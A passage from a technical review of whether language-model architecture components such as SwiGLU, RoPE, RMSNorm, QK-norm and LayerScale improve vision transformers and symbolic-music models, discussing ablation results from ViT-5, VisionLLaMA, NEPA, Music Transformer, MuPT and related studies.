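| ViT-5 | 86.00% |

The ViT-5 paper concludes that directly transferring a language model's configuration is insufficient, but most of the available gain on this test did carry over from text. LLaMA's set of changes improves on the plain model by 0.88 points, about three-quarters of ViT-5's 1.15-point gain, and beats DeiT-III's set by 0.34. The only adaptation it needed was a two-dimensional RoPE.

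Almost all of the improvement came from SwiGLU and RoPE together. RMSNorm added 0.03 points and QK-norm added 0.02, much less than the 0.20 and 0.08 points that the large model lost without them in the first table. Either RMSNorm and QK-norm help more in combination with the rest of ViT-5, or the differences are mostly noise.

Other studies give no reason to expect an accuracy gain from RMSNorm. Chu and colleagues found that LayerNorm gave better final accuracy on images and took only 2% longer per training step, so they kept it. In *Adapting LLaMA Decoder to Vision Transformer* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2024), RMSNorm raised a tiny model's accuracy by 0.2 points and lowered a base-sized model's by 0.3. These results fit Zhang and Sennrich's original finding that RMSNorm matches LayerNorm's quality and saves time, although a 2% saving is a weak reason to switch.

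### Larger gains in image generation

ViT-5 and VisionLLaMA also work inside SiT, a diffusion transformer for images. VisionLLaMA combines SwiGLU and two-dimensional RoPE with LayerNorm. The table shows FID (lower is better) before and after each design replaces SiT's plain transformer.

| Size of generator | ViT-5 | VisionLLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 57.6 → 47.7 (−17%) | 58.2 → 53.9 (−7%) |
| Base | 33.0 → 29.0 (−12%) | 35.5 → 29.5 (−17%) |
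| Large | 14.9 → 13.7 (−8%) | 19.3 → 14.3 (−26%) |
| Extra large | 12.6 → 12.0 (−5%) | 17.0 → 12.2 (−28%) |

The gain from ViT-5 shrinks as the generator grows, while the gain from VisionLLaMA increases. Training length may explain part of this. Chu and colleagues trained every size of VisionLLaMA for 400,000 steps, whereas Wang, Ren and colleagues trained the two larger sizes of ViT-5 for 800,000, which gave a slower baseline more time to catch up. But longer training doesn't always remove the gain. After 7 million steps, with guidance towards the image's category, the largest ViT-5 generator scored 1.84, better than the plain one's 2.06.

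VisionLLaMA helps much less with ordinary classification. Compared with DeiT-III, it is 0.2 points better at the small size, 0.2 worse at the base size and 0.1 better at the large size. Tests on ImageNet classification alone would therefore have missed the large gains these parts bring to image generation. Training may also contribute to the difference between tasks, because Chu and colleagues kept the settings that DeiT-III's developers had searched for, which made the classification baseline unusually well tuned.

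An outside group has since used ViT-5's blocks to reconstruct pictures from lensless cameras, whose sensors record a scrambled pattern. In *RTLViT*, Kabuli, Ponomarenko and Waller (2026) found that six small ViT-5 blocks gave better reconstructions than an older vision transformer with almost exactly the same number of parameters, about one million. However, they trained the ViT-5 version with a learning rate ten times as high, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the architecture.

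### SwiGLU, LayerScale and "over-gating"

LayerScale multiplies the output of each attention or feed-forward part $F$ by a learned vector $\lambda$, one number per component, before adding it to the residual path:

$$x_{\text{new}}=x+\lambda\odot F(x)$$

Every component of $\lambda$ starts at 0.0001 in ViT-5, as in Zhao and colleagues' test on text. Wang, Ren and colleagues tested a base-sized classifier and an extra-large image generator with LayerScale alone, SwiGLU alone, both, and neither.

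| | Accuracy with GELU | Accuracy with SwiGLU | FID with GELU | FID with SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without LayerScale | 83.86% | 83.94% | 15.80 | 15.48 |
| With LayerScale | 84.16% | 83.70% | 14.57 | 16.22 |

SwiGLU raises accuracy by 0.08 points without LayerScale but lowers it by 0.46 points with LayerScale. In the same comparison, LayerScale raises the accuracy of a GELU network by 0.30 points and lowers that of a SwiGLU network by 0.24. If the two changes acted independently, the model with both would score 84.24%, more than half a point above the measured result. A test of SwiGLU on images can therefore show a gain or a loss, depending on whether the baseline has LayerScale.

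The same pattern appears in image generation, where SwiGLU improves FID by 0.32 without LayerScale and worsens it by 1.65 with LayerScale. The generator has a different size and training task, so these results come from separate training runs, which makes an unlucky run an unlikely explanation for the pattern.

Wang, Ren and colleagues call the problem over-gating. SwiGLU multiplies each hidden component by a gate computed from the input. LayerScale multiplies each output component by a learned number that is the same for every input, which they regard as a static gate. They propose that each method filters out some components, and that using both leaves the model's internal vectors too sparse, with too many values near zero.

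The accuracy figures don't establish this explanation, because the researchers report no measurement of sparsity. There is also a mathematical reason for caution. The last step of a feed-forward layer multiplies its hidden vector $h$ by a matrix $W_2$, and LayerScale can be absorbed into that matrix:

$$\lambda\odot(hW_2)=h\,\big(W_2\,\text{diag}(\lambda)\big)$$

Any network with LayerScale is therefore equivalent to some network without it. Adding LayerScale to a SwiGLU model cannot limit what the model can compute, so the loss of accuracy must come from training. The model could still become too sparse during training, but there could also be a simpler problem, such as a learning rate that no longer suits the network.

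That simpler explanation is plausible because Wang, Ren and colleagues largely followed DeiT-III's training settings, which its developers had worked out for a network with GELU and LayerScale, the combination that performed best. Tuning the learning rate separately for each of the four combinations would show how much of the penalty remains.

They also suggest that over-gating may harm larger models less. They describe small models as the most sensitive to SwiGLU, but in their results SwiGLU lowers the score more as model size increases, by 0.29, 0.46 and then 0.51 points. The comparison of parts lists is more consistent with their suggestion about over-gating. The model built from LLaMA's list scored 85.73%, and the one built from the list modelled on GPT-oss, which differs only by adding LayerScale or its equivalent, scored 85.64%. That 0.09-point drop is well below the 0.24 points lost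 when they added LayerScale to a base-sized SwiGLU model.

### SwiGLU with LayerScale in other models

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Embedding Prediction Makes Strong Vision Learners*, used SwiGLU and LayerScale together without any such penalty. Their model, NEPA, borrows the training task of a GPT-style model as well as its parts. It reads an image patch by patch behind a causal mask and predicts the vector that represents the next patch. The researchers then train it further on labelled pictures and measure its accuracy. After 100,000 steps of the first stage, the results were:

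| Parts added to a plain vision transformer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.2% |
| LayerScale | 77.4% |
| LayerScale, RoPE | 80.2% |
| LayerScale, RoPE, SwiGLU | Training failed |
| LayerScale, RoPE, QK-norm | 81.1% |
| LayerScale, RoPE, QK-norm, SwiGLU | 81.3% |

With QK-norm in place, SwiGLU added 0.2 points to a model that already had LayerScale. In a longer run, SwiGLU reached 83.8%, against 83.6% for a lightly tuned GELU version. Over-gating, if it exists, is therefore not a general property of image transformers. Xu and colleagues started LayerScale at 0.00001, lower than in ViT-5, so a low starting value alone doesn't cause over-gating.

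Without QK-norm, the SwiGLU version either failed to train or needed a much smaller learning rate, which left it underfitted. A test of SwiGLU alone in this model would therefore have failed more because of the attention scores than because of SwiGLU. LayerScale slightly reduced the final accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to smaller gradients that slow the second stage. They kept it because it steadied the first stage, but they had to freeze the layer that turns patches into vectors to limit the drop in accuracy. Without the freeze, the LayerScale model reached only 73.1%.

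The best result for SwiGLU on images comes from Wang, Shao and colleagues, who converted a vision transformer into a LLaMA-style model one part at a time. SwiGLU raised accuracy from 73.8% to 74.3% in a tiny model and from 81.5% to 82.0% in a base-sized one. Their list of parts doesn't include LayerScale. Chu and colleagues found no difference between SwiGLU and GELU in a large model. In most of these classifiers, SwiGLU helps slightly or not at all, and the only clear loss is in ViT-5, where it was combined with LayerScale.

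*UniViTAR* (Qiao, Gan and colleagues, 2025) combined two-dimensional RoPE, SwiGLU, RMSNorm, QK-norm and LayerScale, and added an extra RMSNorm inside each feed-forward layer. Its largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, averaged 83.5% on six image-recognition tests without training on those tests' labels, ahead of a rival with about 6 billion parameters at 82.5%. This shows that a strong model can use both SwiGLU and LayerScale, but the researchers trained no version without one of them, so the result doesn't show whether either part helps. They also trained the model on images at their native resolution and had it learn from another vision model, so the architecture may have had little to do with the result.

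### Giving RoPE a second dimension

The two-dimensional RoPE that Chu and colleagues describe rotates half of the pairs of components according to the row and half according to the column. For a query at row $r$ and column $c$ and a key at row $r'$ and column $c'$, the score is

$$\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{row pairs}}\text{Re}\left[q_pk_p^*e^{i(r-r')\theta_p}\right]+\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{column pairs}}\text{Re}\left[q_pk_p^*e^{i(c-c')\theta_p}\right]$$

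The patch directly above is now one row away and zero columns away, whatever the width of the image.

Two-dimensional RoPE helps mainly with image sizes not used in training. Chu and colleagues trained a small model on 224×224 images, where it reached 81.5% accuracy with one-dimensional RoPE and 81.6% with two-dimensional RoPE. On 448×448 images, accuracy fell to almost zero with the one-dimensional version and to 79.5% with the two-dimensional version. Rescaling the coordinates raised the latter to 80.3%. When an image's sides are twice as long, rescaling halves every row and column number, so no distance is longer than those in training.

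Testing at only the training resolution would have missed nearly all of this benefit. It would also have missed nearly all of the benefit over learned absolute positions, the standard in older vision transformers. Chu and colleagues' large model scored about the same as DeiT-III at 224×224 (84.6% against 84.5%) but led by 79.1% to 76.5% at 768×768. Wang, Ren and colleagues report a similar advantage for ViT-5, which shows no noticeable loss between 224 and 512 pixels.

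RoPE brought a much larger gain in NEPA, 2.8 points at the training resolution. Xu and colleagues also added RoPE to a masked autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing hidden patches, but its accuracy stayed at 85.6%. They suggest that RoPE mainly helps models that predict patches in order. If so, RoPE's benefit depends on the training task, and language models gain from it more because they predict the next token than because they work with text.

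Chu and colleagues' results with masked autoencoders seem to conflict with this, since VisionLLaMA's combination of RoPE and SwiGLU raised accuracy from 83.2% to 84.0%. Model size may explain the difference, because that gain was for a base-sized model and their large model improved only from 85.4% to 85.5%. Xu and colleagues probably also modified a large autoencoder, since its score matches that of the large one in their main comparison. If so, both groups found almost no gain at that size. Further training on labels may also hide differences. When Chu and colleagues froze the large model and trained only a linear classifier on top, VisionLLaMA scored 3.6 points higher.

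### Can RoPE tell an image from its mirror image?

ViT-5 keeps learned absolute positions alongside RoPE. Wang, Ren and colleagues argue that RoPE alone would leave the model unable to detect certain flips. Rearranging an image's patches in mirror order, without changing the patches themselves, keeps every pair of patches the same distance apart, and they state that the model would treat the two images as equivalent.

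This is true only in a special case, because RoPE encodes the direction of an offset as well as its size. For one pair of components, write $qk^*=a+ib$, and let $\varphi$ be the column offset times the rotation speed. The contribution to the score is

$$\text{Re}\left[(a+ib)e^{i\varphi}\right]=a\cos\varphi-b\sin\varphi$$

Mirroring the patches changes $\varphi$ to $-\varphi$, which turns the minus sign in the score into a plus. The two scores are equal only if $b\sin\varphi=0$. With $q=k=1$, $b$ is zero and the score is $\cos\varphi$, which is the same on the left and the right. With $q=1$ and $k=i$, the score is $\sin\varphi$, which is positive for a patch on one side and negative on the other. A model can learn queries and keys like these, so RoPE alone does not prevent it from distinguishing an image from its mirror image.

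RoPE discards absolute position, so moving every patch three columns to the right leaves all the attention scores unchanged. The edges of the image still provide some clues about absolute position, since a patch in the leftmost column has no neighbours on its left.

Wang, Ren and colleagues did not report a version of ViT-5 without absolute positions, so they have not shown that the model needs them. Results elsewhere are mixed. Wang, Shao and colleagues added learned positions to RoPE and gained 0.6 points in a tiny model but nothing in a base-sized one. Chu and colleagues saw no gain in a small model, and Qiao and colleagues removed absolute positions.

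### Why register tokens needed positions

Register tokens are extra learned vectors added to the sequence of patches that represent no part of the image. After finding artifacts in the attention maps of vision transformers, Darcet and colleagues introduced register tokens in 2024 and showed that they could remove the artifacts. The model can use registers as working space and discard them at the end. ViT-5 has four register tokens.

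Wang, Ren and colleagues found that adding ordinary registers to a model with RoPE slightly lowered its score, by 0.09, 0.12 and 0.24 points at the three model sizes. RoPE rotated the patches but not the registers, and an unrotated vector is mathematically equivalent to one at row zero and column zero. The registers therefore behaved as if they were all in one corner of the image, and their attention scores varied with each patch's distance from that corner for no useful reason.

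Applying the same RoPE to registers and patches brought accuracy back to roughly the level without registers. Giving the registers their own rotation speeds raised accuracy by 0.12, 0.14 and 0.25 points over using no registers. The loss and recovery follow the same pattern at all three model sizes, which is some evidence that they are real, although only the large model's changes exceed Chu and colleagues' threshold of 0.2. The number of registers hardly matters, since models with 4, 16 and 64 scored within 0.04 points of one another.

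Here, two useful changes interfere with each other. A researcher who added registers to a RoPE model in the usual way would have reported that registers don't help, which is true of that particular combination.

### A causal mask that hid the image

The causal mask is essential to GPT-style generation, but it can make an image classifier fail. When Wang, Shao and colleagues added the mask during their conversion, accuracy fell to 0.1%, the same as guessing at random among ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

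The cause was the position of the class token, the extra token whose final vector the classifier uses. In a standard vision transformer it comes first in the sequence, so with a causal mask it could not attend to any of the image and produced the same output for every picture. The researchers call this attention collapse. Moving the class token to the end, where it could attend to every patch, restored accuracy to 71.9% in the tiny model and 80.6% in the base-sized one. To check the diagnosis, they left the token at the front and removed the mask for that token alone. Training again succeeded.

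Even with this repair, the mask lowered accuracy by 2.6 points in the tiny model and 1.1 in the base-sized one. A soft mask recovered some of the loss by letting every token attend in both directions early in training, then switching to causal attention. The final tiny model reached 75.0%, compared with 73.8% for the original vision transformer, but the comparison isn't fair because the researchers did not retune the original model in the same way. They had also blended training pictures less strongly, which alone raised the tiny model's accuracy by 1.1 points. The final base-sized model reached 81.6%, compared with 81.5% for the original. In segmentation, the causal models remained about two points behind, perhaps because a patch near the top of an image cannot use anything below it.

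In NEPA, the causal mask, which hides later image patches from the model, helped during the first stage of training. Removing it at that stage lowered the eventual accuracy from 76.8% to 73.6%, because a model that can see the next patch learns little from predicting it. Once Xu and colleagues moved on to classification, removing the mask raised accuracy from 81.3% to 82.5%. The mask's effect therefore changed with the task, even though the images and the network were the same. When a part of a language model fails on images, the task is at least as likely a cause as the data.

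### QK-norm went from text to images and back

*Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (2020) proposed QK-norm and tested it on translation for five language pairs with little training data. It raised BLEU, the standard translation score, by an average of 0.928 points. The researchers planned to check whether the gain would shrink with more data.

Applying LayerNorm to the attention queries and keys can stabilize the training of large vision transformers. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) describes models of around 8 billion parameters whose loss diverged after a few thousand steps. Their attention scores had grown so large that each token put nearly all its weight on a single other token. Normalizing the queries and keys prevented the divergence, and the full model of 22 billion parameters used the same method.

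*Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) then made it possible to study the problem with less compute. The researchers tested QK-norm, the remedy from the vision model, on transformers whose sizes differed by a factor of about a thousand. The loss diverged at both sizes without QK-norm, but adding it let a model with 1.2 billion parameters train at the very high learning rate of 0.3. They suggest that attention scores grow so fast because each is the product of a query and a key, so if training doubles the weights that produce both, the score quadruples.

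QK-norm has since returned to language models. Wang, Ren and colleagues cite two recent examples, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, as their reason for trying it in ViT-5. It removed spikes in the training loss there but raised accuracy by only 0.08 to 0.17 points. It gave no benefit in the masked autoencoder that Xu and colleagues tested, where training was already stable.

Smaller models can be unstable too. *QUEST* (2026) found that an ordinary base-sized vision transformer trained unstably with a published recipe. The paper proposes normalizing the keys but not the queries, and reports stable training across learning rates and better results.

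QK-norm doesn't guarantee stability. *Deeper Inside Deep ViT* (2025) found that training was unstable even in versions of the 22-billion-parameter design with at most 86 million parameters. In that design the feed-forward layer runs beside attention instead of after it, and QK-norm doesn't limit the feed-forward layer's output. Training became stable for hundreds of epochs only after the paper normalized that output as well and added a penalty on large gradients.

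## Do the gains hold for music written as notes?

Written music needs less conversion than images because a score is already a sequence of discrete symbols, and a GPT-style model can learn to predict the next one. But the order of the symbols is less informative than in prose. Notes that sound together have to be listed one after another, and a phrase may return a thousand tokens later. Most architecture research on written music has therefore focused on position and attention rather than normalization or the feed-forward layer.

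### How notes become tokens

MIDI, the standard format for electronic instruments, records which keys a player presses, when, and how hard. *Music Transformer* (Huang, Vaswani and colleagues, 2018) represented piano performances in this format with 388 kinds of note-event tokens. These record time in steps of 10 milliseconds and loudness at 32 levels. A minute of piano takes about 2,000 tokens, where a fixed time grid with the same detail would need 6,000 to 18,000.

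ABC notation represents a score as plain text. With an eighth note as the unit, "G2 G2 G4 |" means two quarter notes and a half note on G, followed by a bar line. The text keeps the metre, which a recorded performance doesn't mark, but loses the player's timing and touch.

An ABC file normally gives the whole of one part before the next begins. In a 32-bar duet, the two players' notes for the same bar are therefore 32 bars apart in the file. In *MuPT*, Qu, Bai and colleagues (2024) rearranged their scores so that all the parts of a bar are next to each other, with a special marker around each group. The training loss fell slightly, but that alone is weak evidence of better learning, because the added markers are easy to predict and so lower the average loss.

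Music also repeats at regular intervals. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Museformer* by dividing the number of notes two bars share by the number of distinct notes across both. Two four-note bars with three notes in common score 3/5. On average, a bar resembled the two bars before it and the bars 4, 8, 12 and so on before it. In their multi-instrument songs, a bar takes 158 tokens on average, so the bar eight back is roughly 1,260 tokens away. The exact distance depends on how many notes come in between, so a model given only token positions can't use a fixed distance to find that bar.

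### Relative attention in Music Transformer

Relative attention, which Shaw and colleagues introduced for machine translation in 2018, gives attention direct access to the distance between two tokens. The model learns a vector $e_r$ for each distance $r$ and adds a second product to the usual score:

$$\text{score}(i,j)=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j+q_i\cdot e_{j-i}}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

A query can then give more weight to the token four places back, whatever that token is. This is useful in Bach's four-part chorales, which Huang and colleagues wrote out as soprano, alto, tenor and bass for each sixteenth note in turn, so the token four places back is always the same voice one step earlier.

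The original implementation stored a copy of the distance vector for every pair of tokens. For a sequence of 2,048 tokens and vectors of 512 numbers, that takes 8.5 gigabytes per layer. But a causal model needs only 2,048 distances, so Huang and colleagues multiplied the queries by one table of distance vectors, which takes 4.2 megabytes. The result has a column for each distance, whereas attention needs a column for each key. A step they call "skewing" moves the numbers into place. Here it is for three tokens, where the columns of the first matrix stand for distances of two, one and zero tokens back:

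$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2&3\\4&5&6\\7&8&9\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}0&1&2&3\\0&4&5&6\\0&7&8&9\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}0&1&2\\3&0&4\\5&6&0\\7&8&9\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}3&0&4\\5&6&0\\7&8&9\end{pmatrix}$$

The procedure adds a column of zeros on the left, rearranges the resulting twelve numbers in order into rows of three, and drops the top row. The 6 is the second token's product for distance zero, and it ends up in the second row and second column, where that token attends to itself. The 4 belongs to a position before the start of the piece, and it ends up above the diagonal, where the causal mask removes it.

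The memory needed for the attention scores still grows with the square of the sequence length, but the longest sequence that fit on a 16-gigabyte processor rose from 650 tokens to 3,500.

Huang and colleagues trained on about 1,100 performances from a piano competition. In the table, local attention means each block of 512 tokens attends only to itself and the previous block.

| Model | Loss on held-out piano music |
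|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.969 |
| LSTM with attention | 1.959 |
| Plain transformer | 1.861 |
| Plain transformer, local attention | 1.863 |
| Relative attention | 1.835 |
| Relative attention, local | 1.840 |

Relative attention lowered the loss by 0.026 in the full version and 0.023 in the local one, each about a quarter of the gain from replacing an LSTM with a plain transformer. The paper doesn't report how much results vary between seeds, but two gains of nearly the same size are less likely to be luck than one.

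On the chorales the loss fell further, from 0.417 to 0.357, but the comparison is less clean because the relative model's vectors were twice as long. When both models also received voice labels and a clearer signal of absolute position, the gap shrank from 0.060 to 0.023. This suggests that much of the benefit of relative attention on the chorales was probably information about the four-voice grid, which a model can also get from its input. The largest gain came when the model had to write a full performance around a given melody, where the loss fell from 2.066 to 1.786. The paper doesn't explain why this improvement was more than ten times the one on piano music alone.

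Listeners also preferred relative attention. They heard two continuations of the same opening and chose the more musical one. They preferred relative attention to the plain transformer in 23 comparisons, preferred the plain transformer in 6, and rated the two equal in 1. But they preferred the plain transformer to the LSTM in only 5 of 30 comparisons and the LSTM in 22, although the transformer's loss was about 0.1 lower. Loss is evidently an unreliable guide to what listeners prefer, which limits what we can conclude from the results in this section that consist only of a loss.

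Three people judged each pair, so the test's 30 comparisons rest on only ten pieces from each model. The continuations lasted 10 to 15 seconds, too short to reveal much about long-range structure. But Huang and colleagues observed that music generated with relative attention stayed coherent at twice the length used in training, while the plain transformer's output deteriorated. Two-dimensional RoPE showed a similar advantage on images larger than those in training.

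OpenAI's MuseNet, which followed in 2019, was a GPT-2-style model for music with several instruments. It used the optimized attention code of the Sparse Transformer. OpenAI also added embeddings designed for music, so MuseNet was not simply a language model trained on new data. One embedding tracked the passage of time and was the same for every note in a chord. Others marked a note's place in its chord and a passage's place in the piece. OpenAI presented samples of the music but no comparison with these embeddings removed, so MuseNet is evidence that the general design works on music, but not that any one part of it helps.

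### MuPT and a scaling law for scarce music

MuPT is closer to a current language model. Qu and colleagues trained five versions, with 190 million to 4.23 billion parameters, on 33.6 billion tokens of ABC notation. They took RMSNorm, SwiGLU and RoPE from language models and trained no version without them. They justify SwiGLU by citing Shazeer's result on text. They compared activation functions only as candidates for a term in their scaling law.

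In MuPT's listening test, people preferred its pieces to GPT-4's in 77% of 150 comparisons, and to pieces by humans in 46%, which is not significantly different from half. The design borrowed from text models therefore works on written music, but how much each part contributes is unknown.

The more original part of the work is the Symbolic Music Scaling Law. The usual formula, $L=E+A/N^{\alpha}+B/D^{\beta}$, assumes that every training token is new. Written music is too scarce for that, so developers train on the same pieces several times. Qu and colleagues changed the formula to

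$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D''^{\beta}}+\frac{d}{N^{\alpha}D''^{\beta}}+L_{\text{overfit}}$$

The first three terms are the familiar ones, except that $D''$ replaces the number of training tokens $D$. It discounts repetition:

$$D''=U\,\frac{1-k^{D/U}}{1-k}$$

Here $U$ is the number of different tokens in the collection, $D/U$ is the number of passes over it, and $k$ is the value of each pass relative to the one before. If $k$ were 0.8, three passes would count as $1+0.8+0.64=2.44$, and no amount of repetition could count as more than 5.

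The fourth term makes the value of data depend on model size. The third and fourth terms combine into $(B+d/N^{\alpha})/D''^{\beta}$, so when $d$ is positive, a shortage of data raises the loss of a small model more than that of a large one. Qu and colleagues added the fourth term because the usual formula predicted losses that were too low for small models and too high for large ones.

None of these terms can make the loss rise as training continues, but repeated data eventually does exactly that. The last term handles it:

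$$L_{\text{overfit}}=\text{GELU}\left(k_dD+k_n\log N-k_u\log U-k_{\text{in}}\right)$$

GELU is close to zero for negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. The term therefore stays near zero until training passes a threshold, after which the loss rises linearly. The threshold comes sooner with a larger model and later with a larger collection of music.

Qu and colleagues fitted the formula to their three smallest models and used it to predict the loss curves of the two largest. The table gives $R^2$ for those predictions, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

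| Formula | Whole of training | Before overfitting begins |
|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | −0.09 | 0.00 |
| With the discount for repetition | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Also with the fourth term | 0.86 | 0.987 |
| Also with the overfitting term | 0.96 | 0.986 |

The overfitting term helps only once overfitting has begun. Before then, the discount for repetition helps most, but over the whole of training the biggest improvement comes from the fourth term, which is not directly related to repetition. That term may have been needed because Qu and colleagues fitted losses from partway through training runs, while the learning rate was still falling, rather than because of anything specific to music. Yan and colleagues blame the same shortcut for the error in early scaling laws for text and images.

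The formula was still useful for planning. For a budget of $1.2\times10^{21}$ operations, the usual formula gave a model of 990 million parameters and 6.1 passes over the data, while the new one gave 2.1 billion parameters and 2.8 passes. When Qu and colleagues trained a model with 1.07 billion parameters, it began to overfit after three passes, so following the usual formula would have wasted about half the compute. A model with 1.97 billion parameters reached a loss of 0.529, close to the 0.528 they had predicted for 2.1 billion. They don't give the fitted exponents, so we can't compare them with those for text.

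### Is distance in tokens the right distance?

RoPE, like relative attention, measures the distance between two tokens by their positions in the sequence. In music, the relevant distance may be in seconds, beats or semitones. Several groups have therefore kept RoPE's rotation but calculated the angle from quantities like these instead of token position.

Guo and Dixon (2025), in *Moonbeam*, did this at the largest scale. They trained a model of 839 million parameters on 81,600 hours of MIDI, about 18 billion tokens, and a smaller one of 309 million parameters on less. Each note is one compound token with an onset, duration, octave, pitch class, instrument and loudness. They divided the attention heads into six groups and gave each group $g$ its own coordinate $v_g$:

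$$\text{score}_g(m,n)=\text{Re}\left[q\,k^*e^{i(v_g(m)-v_g(n))\theta_g}\right]$$

The angle depends on the difference in octave in one group, on the difference in duration in another, and so on, with two groups for onset time. This adds no parameters.

The paper tests the change by replacing one part of the smaller model at a time and measuring perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss. Standard attention gave 2.512 and the new version 2.423, a reduction of 0.036 in the loss. Rotating every head by the sum of all the attributes gave 2.512 again, so the separate coordinates seem to matter. Using ordinary learned embeddings instead of ones that preserve musical intervals raised perplexity to 4.216, an effect on the loss about 15 times that of the attention change. Predicting a note's attributes independently instead of one after another raised it to 3.245, about 8 times the effect.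 The paper doesn't report repeating any runs with different seeds.

*DuET* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) gives a more mixed picture. Its model turns a piano performance into sheet music, which requires working out the beats behind a player's uneven timing. Unlike a GPT-style generator, it has two encoders, one for the notes and one for the performance in 20-millisecond frames, and a decoder that writes the score. Zeng and Wang compared rotation by token number, by time, and by time and pitch together, with half of each head's components rotated by time and half by pitch. Their training data included 18,787 pairs of performances and scores from a new collection, Gangqinpu. They ran these comparisons on 39 classical performances and 72 from Gangqinpu, most of them popular music. The table shows the average transcription error in percent.

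| What the decoder reads | Position | Classical | Gangqinpu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and frames in turn | Token number | 9.87 | 3.85 |
| Notes and frames in turn | Time | 13.68 | 3.57 |
| Notes and frames in turn | Time and pitch | 8.68 | 3.07 |
| Notes only | Time | 9.45 | 3.07 |
| Notes only | Time and pitch | 9.37 | 3.30 |
| Frames only | Time | 10.29 | 3.56 |
| Frames only | Time and pitch | 11.76 | 3.98 |

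The finished model, which uses time and pitch, beat the version with token numbers on both collections, even though the latter also received the time between successive notes as an input. But adding pitch to time lowered the error in only three of six comparisons, and replacing token numbers with time alone made the classical results much worse. Each figure comes from a single training run, so we can't tell how much of this pattern is noise. At best, the benefit of using time and pitch depends on the rest of the model, as the benefit of SwiGLU did in ViT-5.

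### Chords as positions

*F-StrIPE* (Agarwal, Wang and Richard, 2025) went further and replaced the position number with a musical label, such as the current chord. Two moments with the same chord then have a distance of zero, however far apart they are in the song. A two-layer transformer generated piano accompaniment from the melodies of Chinese pop songs in the POP909 collection. Its harmony score, out of 100, was 2.7 without any position encoding and 16.6 with chord labels. Labels for the melody's pitch or for the phrase gave 1.9 and 2.1 respectively, worse than no position encoding.

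That comparison did not include RoPE. *Of All StrIPEs* (Agarwal, Wang and Richard, 2025), by the same researchers, adds it, along with RoPEPool, a variant that sums the rotated pairs of components before comparing a query with a key. The harmony scores below are averages over five seeds.

| Position label | RoPE | F-StrIPE | RoPEPool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 4.5 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Chord, numbered within each excerpt | 18.4 | 17.7 | 14.2 |
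| Chord relative to the song's key | 12.0 | 19.7 | 21.1 |
| Notes in the chord | 22.1 | 24.9 | 25.8 |

The choice of label affects the score much more than the choice of method. Giving RoPE the notes of the chord instead of the time adds 17.6 points, while switching from RoPE to RoPEPool with the chord notes adds 3.7. With chords numbered within each excerpt, RoPE is the best of the three. With the chord notes, RoPE scored only 1.8 using the standard fixed rotation speeds, but 22.1 when the model learned the speeds.

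RoPE can distinguish earlier events from later ones, using the same sine term that lets it distinguish an image from its mirror image. But Agarwal and colleagues attribute RoPEPool's success partly to this ability, which they say RoPE lacks.

A more serious problem is that a chord label not only marks a position but also indicates which notes the accompaniment is likely to contain. Agarwal and colleagues found that knowing the time gives 0.0085 nats of information about which pitches occur, while knowing the notes of the chord gives 1.01. Neither paper tests a model that receives the chords as ordinary input, so the gain may come from the extra information rather than from where it enters the network. The models were also weak, with even the best one missing about 77% of the notes in a typical moment of music.

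Museformer changes which tokens attention can reach. Each token attends in full to its own bar and to the bars 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 16, 24 and 32 before it, the distances at which songs tend to repeat. For every other earlier bar, it attends to a single summary token. Near the end of an average song of 15,000 tokens, a token therefore attends to about 1,500 positions. This resembles the strided pattern that lets an image model attend to the pixel above, but here the distances come from statistics on real songs. Yu and colleagues trained on 29,940 songs and report that this choice of bars lowered perplexity and improved musical structure. They found the same pattern of repetition in several other collections, but acknowledge that the chosen bars won't suit every song. The method also requires bar lines, which recorded performances lack.

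### Would more data make these changes unnecessary?

Many of these experiments used small music datasets. With enough examples, a model might learn to work out times and intervals by itself, and a special position encoding would then help less as the data grew.

Aria is the best evidence for this view. In *Scaling Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Symbolic Piano Performance*, Bradshaw, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained it on 60,473 hours of piano music in about 821,000 files, which software had transcribed from YouTube recordings. Music Transformer was trained on 1,100 pieces. Aria has about 650 million parameters and follows the design of LLaMA 3.2, with no attention mechanism made for music. Bradshaw and colleagues also replaced RMSNorm with the older LayerNorm to simplify the model.

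Bradshaw and colleagues asked 46 people with musical training to compare 45-second continuations of short piano openings. Their model, Aria, won 38 comparisons and lost 6 against Anticipatory Music Transformer, an earlier model of written music. It won 15, lost 17 and tied 9 against the human originals. Too few people compared Aria with the originals to establish that it is as good as a human composer, but the excerpts were at least three times as long as those in the Music Transformer test. Bradshaw and colleagues attribute Aria's results mainly to the amount of training data. However, they did not train a generator on less data, and Anticipatory Music Transformer differed from Aria in many other ways.

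Aria also has musical knowledge built into its tokens. With the older scheme, a model must add up every time-shift token between two notes to find the time between them. Bradshaw and colleagues instead cut the music into five-second segments and recorded when each note starts within its segment. If one note starts at 1.2 seconds and another at 0.4 seconds two segments later, the gap is $2\times5+0.4-1.2=9.2$ seconds, however many notes come between them. In early trials they saw unstable rhythm with the older tokens, though they give no figures. Guo and Dixon also chose absolute onset times so that the model would not have to add up time shifts. Tokenization may now do part of what relative attention did for Music Transformer.

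Moonbeam is weak evidence on the other side. Its musical attention lowered the loss, but Guo and Dixon tested that only in their smaller model, with a single amount of music that was less than they used for the larger model. The result therefore doesn't show whether the gain would shrink with more data. Finding out would require training the same model with and without the change on, say, 1%, 10% and all of Aria's recordings. There is even less evidence about RMSNorm and SwiGLU, because none of these groups compared music models trained with and without either one.

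## Do the gains hold for recorded speech and music?

Recorded sound contains far more data than written music, so researchers usually compress it before training a transformer on it. Their compression methods differ widely, which makes it harder to test an architecture change, because a better result may come from the compression instead.

### How a recording becomes tokens

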